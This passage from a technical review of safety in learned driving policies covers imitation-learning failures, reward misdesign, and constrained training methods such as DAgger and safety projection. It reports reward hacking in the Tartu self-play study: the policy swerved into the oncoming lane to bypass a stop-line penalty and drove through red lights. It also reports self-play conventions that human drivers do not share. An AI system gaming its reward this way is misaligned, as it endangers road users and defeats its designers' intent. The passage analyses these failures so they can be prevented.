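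The cloning loss doesn't measure danger, and it can even be lower for a policy that crashes than for one that drives safely. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A policy that drives straight at the obstacle has an average squared error of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. A policy that always passes on the left matches half the drivers exactly and misses the others by three metres, for an average of $(0 + 9)/2 = 4.5$, twice the loss of the policy that hits the obstacle.

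The KE:SAI planner avoids this averaging by using a diffusion model, which can learn several possible paths and commit to one, but that doesn't make the network prefer the safer path. *DAP* (Yer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that losses based on the probabilities of discrete actions can also give a safe deviation and a dangerous one nearly the same value.

### Why a low prediction error can be unsafe

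Displacement error, the usual open-loop score, can rank a dangerous path above a safe one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) compares two paths with a recording of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The first stays in the lane at 70 km/h and has an average error of 18.75 metres, because the car falls another 8.3 metres behind the recording every second. The second keeps the recorded speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right and off the road, and its average error is 0.90 metres. On a simplified NAVSIM score, which includes whether the car stays on the road, the slower path gets 0.70 and the swerve gets zero.

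Averaging error over frames also hides rare, dangerous mistakes. If a policy is 5 centimetres off in 999 frames and 2 metres off in one, its average error is about 5 centimetres. A policy that is 10 centimetres off in every frame scores worse, although it may never hit anything.

The test recordings may also be too easy. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, lead planners to underuse perception. On a straight road with steady traffic, a network can predict well by continuing at the present speed, even if it has learned little about other cars.

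### Copying the drivers' own violations

A policy can also break traffic rules when it copies its demonstrators well. Suppose half the drivers on a road with a 50 km/h limit travel at 50 and half at 60. A policy trained with squared error learns to drive at the average, 55, so it breaks the limit on every trip, even though half the drivers obeyed it. A policy that learns the probability of each speed breaks the limit on half its trips.

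The RL teacher in *DriveZero* outscored a replay of the human driving on all three nuPlan test sets, which shows that human recordings leave room for improvement. The score also includes comfort and progress, so it doesn't measure how often the humans broke rules.

A violation on the road is harder to trace to the training data. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reported on a study in which Tesla's driver-assistance system exceeded speed limits, overtook bicycles and misidentified road signs. Copying human drivers could explain the speeding, but so could a misread sign or a speed setting the company chose.

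A program used as the demonstrator can also pass on bad habits. The usual CARLA expert has access to every vehicle's exact speed and acceleration, so it can safely leave very small margins. A student that copies those margins must judge them from camera and lidar data alone. Nguyen and colleagues made the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain, brake for visible hazards nearby, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. They also stopped it from reacting to things outside the student's view. The student's driving score on the two-kilometre routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's performance stayed the same.

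### What more data and closed-loop imitation can fix

Training on more recordings lowers the error rate and adds examples of rare situations. If a particular hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, 1,800 hours contain an average of 0.18 examples and 80,000 hours contain eight. But collecting that much data is expensive. A talk summary in KE:SAI's *Talks* reports that RL training in reconstructed dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45 per cent and had the same effect as 14 times more pre-training data.

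Training method matters as well as the quantity of data. NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of selected recordings, about 44 times as much as KE:SAI used, yet the smaller KE:SAI policy scored higher in the AlpaSim closed-loop simulator. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data, but it does show that a large advantage in data doesn't guarantee better driving.

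More recordings of the same kind are unlikely to remove the shortcuts, because a driver's last action predicts the next one just as well in the new data. They also don't change what the loss measures, and they make the policy copy typical speeding more accurately. Policies may also learn less from familiar hazards than they seem to. In Fail2Drive, a CARLA test with 100 paired routes, leading policies had memorised how to avoid known obstacles and ignored new ones, according to KE:SAI's *Talks*.

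Closed-loop imitation improves on behaviour cloning by letting the policy practise recovering from its own errors. Canevaro and colleagues replayed recorded traffic, let the policy drive, and rewarded it at every step for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, the same network scored 32.4 with cloning and 86.5 with closed-loop training. Making the cloned network almost 80 times larger raised its score only from about 29 to 32.

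The 54-point gap exaggerates the benefit, because this cloned network was weak for its kind. The best specialised cloned planner in the comparison scored 83.3. When the researchers applied their training to networks adapted from three established planners, scores rose by 1.3 to 5.3 points. The method has also been used outside research benchmarks. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes policies that learned in closed loop in simulators built from real driving data and then ran in a real driver-assistance system.

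Closed-loop practice reduced departures from the drivable area much more than at-fault collisions. In reactive traffic, the policy scored 99.8 out of 100 for staying on the drivable area, against 97.9 for Diffusion Planner, which closes over nine-tenths of the gap to a perfect score. For avoiding at-fault collisions, it scored 94.5 against 93.1, which closes only about a fifth of the gap. The remaining failures included late braking and side collisions. Practice in recovery should correct drifting off the road, but the reward for staying near the human's path still doesn't measure the distance to other vehicles. The policy also earns reward for matching a speeding driver.

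Even this result relied partly on penalties added to imitation. Canevaro and colleagues stopped a training drive and applied a penalty if the car hit something, left the drivable area or strayed too far from the recording. Without the collision rule, the score fell from 86.5 to 79.1.

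## How reward-trained drivers fail

Reinforcement learning avoids the main weakness of cloning, because the policy is trained in the situations its own driving creates. But with no human example to copy, the policy learns good driving only from the reward and the simulator, and a mistake in either can affect how it drives.

When a reward-trained car drives badly, engineers can narrow down the cause by using the training reward to score the bad drive and a better one through the same scene. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the better drive scores higher, the optimisation has failed. If the policy drives well in the simulator but badly elsewhere, the simulator is probably unrealistic.

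### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for faulty rewards in 19 papers on RL for driving. They propose eight checks, each of which looks for one problem:

1. The reward includes hints about how to drive, such as staying in the lane centre, instead of measuring only results.
2. It ranks two drives in the opposite order from people.
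3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. It has a loophole that the policy can learn to use.
5. It leaves out a result that matters, such as passenger comfort.
6. It counts the same result twice.
7. Its designer tuned it by trial and error until the policy drove well.
8. The published description omits the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending a drive.

Problems 1 to 4 are faults in the reward itself, and the rest are warning signs.

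Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher score to a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination than to a parked car. This happens easily when a reward gives points for progress. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, it has 5 points by the halfway mark, so a collision penalty below 5 still leaves it with a higher score than the parked car, which has 0.

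A larger penalty can pass this test and still be far too small. Suppose the penalty is 100 points, and let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed. Driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked when

$$10p + (5 - 100)(1 - p) = 0$$

This gives 9.5 successful trips for every crash, or one collision per 100 km. The break-even distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Gigaflow. At one point per kilometre, the penalty would have to be 829,000 points to make driving worthwhile only at that standard. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would score higher by driving than by parking even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk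 16- or 17-year-old.

A trained policy with a low break-even distance may crash less often than that distance implies, because even a small penalty makes it worthwhile to slow down briefly to avoid a collision. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely means giving up a lot of progress.

Reward terms that hint at how to drive cause subtler problems. Knox and colleagues found such hints in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One was a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit the algorithm and length of training run used for tuning, but its effects with others are unknown. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no automatic way to validate a driving reward,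 and judged it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in complex traffic.

### The Tartu study: a detour around the red light

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the University of Tartu's August 2026 attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, describes in unusual detail how a reward went wrong. The researchers eventually want to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and puts 32 vehicles in a 200-by-200-metre area. Up to 48 more stand near the roadside, and pedestrians cross along fixed paths.

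The main reward terms are as follows, where $v$ is speed in metres per second and each $C$ is a weight between 0 and 1:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ |
| Crossing a stop line on red | $-C$ |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 per step |
| Facing the wrong way in a lane | up to about −0.025 per step |
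| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |

The reward also includes a small term for lane position. The simulator draws the weights at random for each car, as in the self-play training by Rowe and colleagues. For testing, the researchers set the weights to their maximum.

Even then, the reward does badly on Knox and colleagues' risk check. At 50 km/h, a car earns about 3.6 points per kilometre from waypoints five seconds apart and loses about 2.4 points per collision, so a car that crashes every 700 metres still scores higher than a parked one.

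The researchers trained two small networks for eight to ten days each on a single NVIDIA B200 processor. One uses Deep Sets, a simple design that summarises all nearby objects by taking the largest value of each feature, and it trained on 630 years of driving. The other is a transformer, which can relate every object to every other but runs more slowly, and it trained on 57 years. The table shows driving scores out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, and the figures in brackets show the share of the route completed.

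| CARLA test | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

The researchers inspected 110 of the transformer's red-light violations and classed about 16 per cent as reward hacking. In the simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, and the penalty applies only if the car touches that line. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the line and drive through on red. With the weights at their maximum, the policy loses about 0.25 points for one second facing the wrong way, compared with 1 point for crossing the line on red.

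Most of the other 84 per cent came from a mismatch between the training rule and CARLA's rule. The training rule penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. Training gave the policy no incentive to avoid this second case.

The car had no reason to stop at stop signs either. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers set no penalty for failing to stop. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car gave way before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous because the car failed to stop when it needed to.

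An expected-cost limit on red-light violations wouldn't have prevented the detour if it had used the same stop-line test, because that test would have recorded no violations. The definition of a violation has to change, and the researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. *TerraZero*, a self-play system from the company Applied Intuition, closes other loopholes in a similar way. Its cars earn the reward for reaching a goal only if they pass within two metres of it at less than 3 m/s, so they can't collect it by speeding past. At a stop sign, they lose five points unless they stay below a set speed for a minimum time.

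### Why Gigaflow scored higher

Apple's Gigaflow also learned without human driving data and with similar reward terms. It trained on eight artificial CARLA maps, which the simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored into 128 variants, with up to 150 road users at once.

One clear difference is that Gigaflow's policy had 9,500 years of driving experience, 15 times as much as the Tartu Deep Sets policy and 167 times as much as the transformer. In a test where an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge into one, merging became reliable only after 100 billion training steps, or about 950 years of driving, which is more than either Tartu policy had. But experience can't explain everything, because the transformer had far less than the Deep Sets policy and still completed more of the route on all three tests. Gigaflow's network is also about ten times larger, although size made little difference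 in the Tartu team's preliminary experiments.

The maps may matter too. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped in the middle of tight CARLA turns, perhaps because they had encountered nothing similar in Tartu. *TerraZero* provides some evidence that maps matter less than one might expect. A policy trained on only five CARLA towns averaged 0.722 for safety on real-world maps, against 0.740 for the best policy trained on other sources. But that experiment didn't test policies on CARLA, so tight turns could still be part of the explanation.

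Differences in the rules account for much of the gap in scores. On the LAV routes, the Tartu transformer rarely hit anything and scored 17 mainly because it ran red lights and stop signs. Many of these violations weren't dangerous, so the score makes the policy look worse than it is. But Gigaflow ran almost no red lights with what appears to be a very similar penalty, and the Tartu paper doesn't explain why. It's also unclear whether Gigaflow penalized running stop signs, because the Gigaflow paper's main text mentions such a penalty but its detailed list of rewards covers only red lights.

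Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also debugged their simulator extensively, repeatedly training policies, watching videos of the crashes and fixing the simulator errors that caused them. Without these fixes, bugs would have caused most of the recorded incidents once real driving mistakes became very rare. For example, some lanes on the maps had gaps of less than a millimetre between them, which the simulator treated as the edge of the road.

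Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km between incidents comes from a test in which copies of the same policy drove all the other vehicles, with settings that put safety first and less random noise than in training. The figure therefore isn't comparable with human crash rates. Tests with other traffic are better evidence of how robust the policy is. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. They blamed the rest on cars that swerved into it or on scenes that began with a collision. Outside reviewers might have classified the collisions differently, but even the full count is only 0.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 2.2 per cent for the Tartu transformer.

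### Conventions that people don't share

Two cars that meet at a junction avoid a collision if they agree on who goes first. The Tartu reward is the same whichever rule they follow, so self-play may not produce the legal one.

The researchers tested this in 63 scenes, each with one car on a main road and another approaching from a side road behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The cars avoided collisions because the same policy drove both. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time when it pulled out.

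The policy also behaved oddly around pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39 per cent of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front of them in 15 per cent. The car loses no reward for passing close behind a pedestrian as long as it doesn't hit them.

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) describe other habits that come from rewarding only results, such as speeding up unnaturally to reach a goal or swerving too sharply to avoid a collision. They note that simulators often remove a car once it reaches its goal, which encourages it to hurry and leaves less traffic for the remaining cars to handle. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that work but are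 alien to human drivers, and they add a small amount of human driving data to counter this.

More self-play won't necessarily fix the problem, because training doesn't push a policy away from a convention that works among its copies. The designer has to write the traffic rule into the reward or a constraint, or else use human data. Writing the rule down can be difficult. The Tartu researchers, for example, had not found a general way to determine whether a car had yielded at a stop line.

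### Errors learned from the simulator

A policy can also learn to rely on things that are true only in its simulator. In early Tartu experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. The researchers also had to randomly vary how each car responded to steering and acceleration, because without this their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the controls respond differently.

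The other road users in a simulator can be unrealistic too. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and neither moved again. The Tartu researchers conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Gigaflow addresses this by making up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

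Traffic made up only of learned drivers also leaves out many real hazards. *TerraZero* therefore adds scripted ones, including construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Its policy scored 94.2 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a harder nuPlan test built around such hazards, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner. Since training included similar hazards, the result doesn't show how the policy would handle kinds that were missing from training.

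*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) also trained pedestrians and cyclists through self-play. Each type moves differently and has its own reward, and a vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. On the 80 official InterPlan scenes, the policy scored 67.5, compared with 54.2 for a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, but the gap was only 3.5 points on a larger set of 335 scenes. *TerraZero*, which also used scripted pedestrians, scored slightly higher than *SHRED* on both sets, so learned pedestrians aren't clearly better than well-designed scripted ones. *SHRED* also acknowledges that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward and simulator leave them out.

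All of these policies also rely on privileged information from the simulator. The Tartu simulator doesn't model detection errors or objects hidden behind walls, and the researchers say training must include both before the policy can work on a real car. None of these self-play studies tested its policy on a real road.

Stricter limits during training can't correct errors in the simulator. A policy might meet a collision limit only because the simulated tyres grip better than real ones. A guarantee based on a model can fail for the same reason, but its assumptions about grip and driver behaviour are explicit, so engineers can compare them with measurements from the road.

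### When the car stops, or has to crash to learn

Even with a good reward and a realistic simulator, training can settle on a poor policy. The clearest case is a car that learns to stay parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 829,000 for a collision. A beginner that crashes every kilometre loses about 829,000 points per kilometre, while a parked car loses nothing. A skilled driver with one crash every 2 million km would earn about 0.6 points per kilometre, but training may never reach that skill level, because every early attempt to drive lowers the score. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its proper value.

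Excessive caution can also be harder to diagnose. On the larger InterPlan set, *TerraZero* scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. The scores alone don't show whether the policy was too timid or hadn't learned to get around the obstacles.

Discounting future rewards can also make a policy run red lights rather than wait. Suppose a goal worth 1 point lies ten seconds beyond a red light, and running the light carries a penalty of 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions per second, running the light is worth about 0.07. Waiting ten seconds first is worth 0.13, so the car waits. If the light stays red for a minute, waiting is worth less than 0.001, so the car runs it. Gigaflow avoids this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. Its developers report that the policy also waits at much longer lights in the benchmarks, because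 it reacts only to the current scene.

As a policy improves, it also encounters fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Gigaflow therefore skips the roughly 80 per cent of training samples in which the result was close to the critic's prediction, and trains on those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

Reward-trained drivers are most dangerous early in training, because they learn that an action is unsafe by trying it. After 100 million training steps, or about 11 months of simulated driving, Gigaflow's cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing. In a simulator these failures only use computing time, but on a public road they would be unacceptable. A penalty can't prevent the first crash, because the policy learns from it only afterwards, and a limit on average cost allows some crashes by design. Any further trial-and-error training on a real car therefore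 needs a check that can block an unsafe action before the car carries it out.

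## Adding constraints to imitation learning

Engineers can add a safety requirement to imitation learning by changing the training data, adding terms to the loss, or changing the algorithm that minimises it. When nobody can write the requirement down, an algorithm can try to infer it from what the recorded drivers avoided. These methods all shape the policy during training and don't check its actions afterwards.

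### Perturbed recordings and DAgger

The simplest change is to add examples of a car that is slightly out of place to the training data. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a policy at Waymo on about 60 days of human driving plus synthetic examples of this kind. To make them, they moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original endpoint. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

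The researchers then simulated 20 approaches to a bend in which the car started off-centre or at an angle. A policy trained without the perturbed examples never recovered, while one trained with them recovered in half of the approaches, all at the lower starting speeds.

With this method, the designer has to guess in advance which disturbances will matter. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, finds them by letting the policy drive. Ross and colleagues describe the following loop:

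1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy drives, and its mistakes take it into new situations.
3. The expert supplies the correct action for each of those situations.
4. Training adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the driving decisions. Otherwise a poor policy spends its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

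Cloning has an error bound that grows with the square of the length of the drive. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

$J$ and $T$ are as before, and $u$ is again the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. The required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

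The improvement over cloning depends on $u$. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. But no expert can undo a collision with a pedestrian, and for mistakes like that $u$ can be as large as $T$. With 300 decisions and an error rate of 0.001, the main term of the bound is then $300 \times 300 \times 0.001 = 90$, the same as for cloning. DAgger's guarantee is therefore much stronger against drifting out of the lane than against a single fatal error.

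Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track where a steering error can send the kart over the edge. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off the track.

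### Learning from takeovers

DAgger is demanding for the expert, who must supply corrections without controlling the car. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) points out that people in this position tend to react late and then overcorrect. Letting an unfinished policy continue after a mistake would also be dangerous on a real road. HG-DAgger, a human-gated variant, lets a supervisor take over at any time and trains only on the stretches that the supervisor drove.

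Spencer and colleagues also use the periods when the supervisor did not intervene. They assume that the policy's actions during these periods were good enough, and that a takeover means the car had reached a bad state. Their algorithm turns both kinds of evidence into constraints on the policy's estimate of how good each action is. In real and simulated driving tests, the policy learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute in total. However, the limit it learns depends on when the supervisor chooses to take over. A nervous supervisor teaches a stricter limit than a relaxed one, and either limit may not match a safety requirement.

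Takeovers can also come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 metres from a pedestrian. It must brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop in time. If the supervisor waits one second before braking, 15 metres remain and the car must brake at 7.5 m/s². A policy that imitates this recording learns to carry on for a second and then brake hard.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai to train a separate network to score candidate driving plans. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and after the driver intervened. The candidates include copies of the human correction that start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. Since some takeovers are unnecessary, they also include the deployed policy's own plans and random variations of them.

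Training then replaced the recorded path with the best candidate, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if the candidate scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of the targets in that window. Without these two restrictions, the success rate fell from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent.

The researchers tested the retrained policy in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs. A run succeeded if the policy produced valid paths and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The table gives success rates as percentages.

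| Policy | All scenes | Cars cutting in | Left turns across traffic | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 70.9 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 40.8 |
| Direct imitation of takeovers | 75.3 | 84.9 | 63.8 | 38.8 |
| Ren and colleagues | 81.6 | 92.7 | 72.3 | 51.0 |

Direct imitation helped overall but did slightly worse than the deployed policy in two categories. The drops amount to about five scenes in one category and one scene in the other, so they could be due to chance. The gain from correcting the timing is larger and appears in every column. All these figures come from log replay, in which the other road users can't react.

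This method has no rule forbidding collisions. Some of the time-shifted paths left the drivable area, and only the scoring network's learned scores kept them out of the training targets. *TakeAD* (2025) also relies on preferences rather than explicit rules. It first trains on expert takeovers in the manner of DAgger, then uses preference optimisation to make the expert's choice more probable relative to a rejected one.

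### Penalties in the imitation loss

An explicit rule can enter through the loss. At each future time step, the network that Bansal and colleagues trained outputs a top-down map $B(x,y)$ of the probability that its car will occupy each point. They penalised any overlap with other road users:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\text{Obj}(x,y)$$

$W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the map in pixels, and $\text{Obj}(x,y)$ is 1 where the recording shows another road user and 0 elsewhere. A similar term penalises overlap with anything that isn't road. Both terms are differentiable, so their gradients give the direction to shift the path during training, without trial and error.

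On ordinary recordings, the collision term soon stops having any effect. The human drivers didn't hit anything, so once the policy predicts paths close to theirs, the overlap is almost zero. The perturbed recordings solve this, because some of their paths run through other vehicles or over the kerb. Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept these paths in the training set.

But the imitation loss rewards the policy for copying those bad paths, while the penalties discourage it. The researchers therefore switched the imitation loss off for a random half of the training examples, a technique they call imitation dropout. They compared five versions in 20 simulated approaches to a parked car:

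| Version | Collisions with the parked car |
|---|---|
| Cloning | about half |
| + perturbed recordings | about half |
| + collision, road and other added losses | about half |
| + half weight on imitation | about half |
| + imitation dropout, at full weight | 10% |

The last row replaces the half weight with dropout. In a few runs, the car approached the obstacle so fast that it may not have had time to get around it, so 10 per cent isn't necessarily the policy's own error rate. More surprisingly, the penalties alone made little difference, and the policy kept hitting the parked car as long as every example also rewarded imitation.

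Imitation dropout also had a drawback. In a test with a slow car ahead, this version tried to overtake too aggressively in two of the 20 runs and grazed the left edge of the road, despite the penalty for leaving it. Bansal and colleagues also used this version to drive a real car. It handled turns and stop signs, but they judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

### Separate steps for imitation and safety

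Any penalty of this kind needs a weight, and there may be no good value. Suppose the recorded driver accelerates at 2 m/s² in a situation where anything above 1 m/s² is unsafe. A policy that minimises the squared imitation error plus $\lambda$ times the squared violation chooses

$$a = 1 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

This gives 1.5 m/s² for $\lambda = 1$, 1.1 for $\lambda = 9$ and 1.01 for $\lambda = 99$. No finite weight brings the acceleration down to 1 m/s². Cao and Borrelli (2026) prove in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that squared penalties have this bias whenever the constraint forces the policy to depart from the demonstrations. Raising the weight reduces the bias but requires smaller training steps, which slow learning.

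Their alternative keeps the two goals apart. It needs a safety filter, a program that takes a proposed action and returns the nearest safe one. An action counts as safe here only if the car can still stay within its limits afterwards. Let $C(x_i)$ be the set of safe actions in training state $x_i$, and let $\Pi_{C(x_i)}$ be the filter's choice. Training alternates between two operations:

- **One imitation step** moves the policy's actions towards the demonstrations, as in ordinary cloning.
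- **A block of safety steps** then moves them towards the filter's choices, by reducing

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\pi_\theta(x_i) - \Pi_{C(x_i)}(\pi_\theta(x_i))\big\|^2$$

A state whose action is already safe contributes nothing to this sum. In the example, suppose the imitation step has pushed the acceleration to 1.5 m/s² and each safety step removes 30 per cent of the excess over 1. Five safety steps leave about 17 per cent of the excess, and ten leave about 3 per cent. The number of safety steps controls the remaining violation, so the designer doesn't have to balance safety against imitation in a single sum. The block grows slowly during training, from one step to eight over 300 passes through the data in the main experiment.

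Cao and Borrelli prove that violations on the training states shrink to zero if the following conditions hold:

- The safe actions in each state form a convex set, so any mixture of two safe actions is also safe, and the filter finds the exact nearest one.
- Each safety step moves the policy's actions mainly towards the safe set.
- Each imitation step moves them mainly towards the demonstrations.
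- The number of safety steps per block grows without limit, while the violations at the start of each block stay bounded.

The convexity condition can easily fail in traffic, as in the earlier example of an obstacle that drivers can pass on either side. The conditions on the training steps are also hard to meet. One set of network weights produces the actions for all states, so correcting the action in one state changes the actions in others.

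The theorem also limits how much imitation suffers. Let $\kappa$ and $\kappa_S$ measure how far the imitation and safety steps stray from their intended directions, with 0 meaning not at all. If they add up to less than 1, the policy ends up no further from the best safe imitation than

$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_\star$$

where $d_\star$ is the distance from the demonstrated actions to the safe set. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\kappa_S = 0.2$, for example, the limit is 43 per cent of $d_\star$.

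The main experiment used a simulated racing car on an L-shaped track. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed too far sideways or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. All the learned policies used DAgger to collect data, and none had a filter during the test.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
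| Expert program with safety filter | none | 5.219 s |
| Imitation of the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (6%) | 5.136 s |
| Separate imitation and safety steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The method matched the lap time of plain imitation with far fewer violations, but it needed more computing during training. The designer still has to set a weight, which scales the size of the safety steps. At the three smallest values tested, 13 per cent of episodes had a violation, and at the two largest only about 1 per cent did, so the designer only has to choose a large enough value. With the penalty method, by contrast, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 increased violations from 6 to 21 per cent and slowed the car.

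The theorem doesn't explain this result, because its conditions didn't hold. The filter corrected the action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states in the safety blocks. Between 88 and 95 per cent of the change from the safety steps occurred in states that needed no correction, so $\kappa_S$ was about 0.94 or higher. The safe set wasn't convex either, and the filter approximated the nearest safe action by testing 57 candidates.

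Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the data instead. They took the final DAgger dataset from a run with safety steps and trained a new policy on it by plain cloning, which had violations in 13 of 360 episodes. A policy cloned from the dataset of a run without safety steps had violations in 110 of 360. The safety steps apparently changed where the car went while DAgger was collecting examples, and the expert's actions in those places were safer to copy. They didn't repeat this test with datasets from penalty-trained policies, so a well-chosen penalty might improve the data too.

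### Demonstrations that violate the constraints

Cao and Borrelli assume that every training state has at least one safe action. With several requirements, there may be no action that meets them all, as in the earlier example where a pedestrian steps out in front of a car whose braking is limited for comfort. In the toy experiment by Andrews and colleagues, the limit on total acceleration was 2.5 m/s², but the expert braked for pedestrians at 2 to 3 m/s². Discarding the recordings that broke the limit would have removed many of the emergencies the policy most needed to learn from.

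One method builds on the augmented Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained optimisation. Training alternates between minimising the imitation loss plus a penalty for each constraint, and increasing each constraint's Lagrange multiplier in proportion to the remaining violation. If some policy can satisfy all the constraints, the multipliers settle at finite values. If none can, some multipliers keep growing, and the policy approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared violations.

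That sum treats all constraints alike, which is how equally ranked constraints end in a compromise that still hits the pedestrian. Andrews and colleagues therefore give each group of constraints its own penalty coefficient, $\gamma_A$ for acceleration and $\gamma_B$ for pedestrian safety. The policy then approaches the smallest value of

$$\gamma_A \times (\text{violation of A})^2 + \gamma_B \times (\text{violation of B})^2$$

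and training gradually reduces $\gamma_A$ relative to $\gamma_B$. In the experiment, the ratio fell from 1/3 to 1/45 over 15 rounds. Applied to the earlier example, in which the car had to brake at 5.63 m/s² and the comfort limit was 4, equal coefficients give 4.8 m/s², a ratio of 1/3 gives 5.2, and a ratio of 1/45 gives 5.59.

The theorem says that in the limit where the ratio reaches zero, the policy follows the strict ranking described earlier, with imitating the expert as the last priority. This holds for convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one. The only evidence that the ranking also works for networks is the toy experiment, in which the policy had no collisions in 2,000 test drives. That result is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15 per cent.

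### Inferring constraints from what drivers avoid

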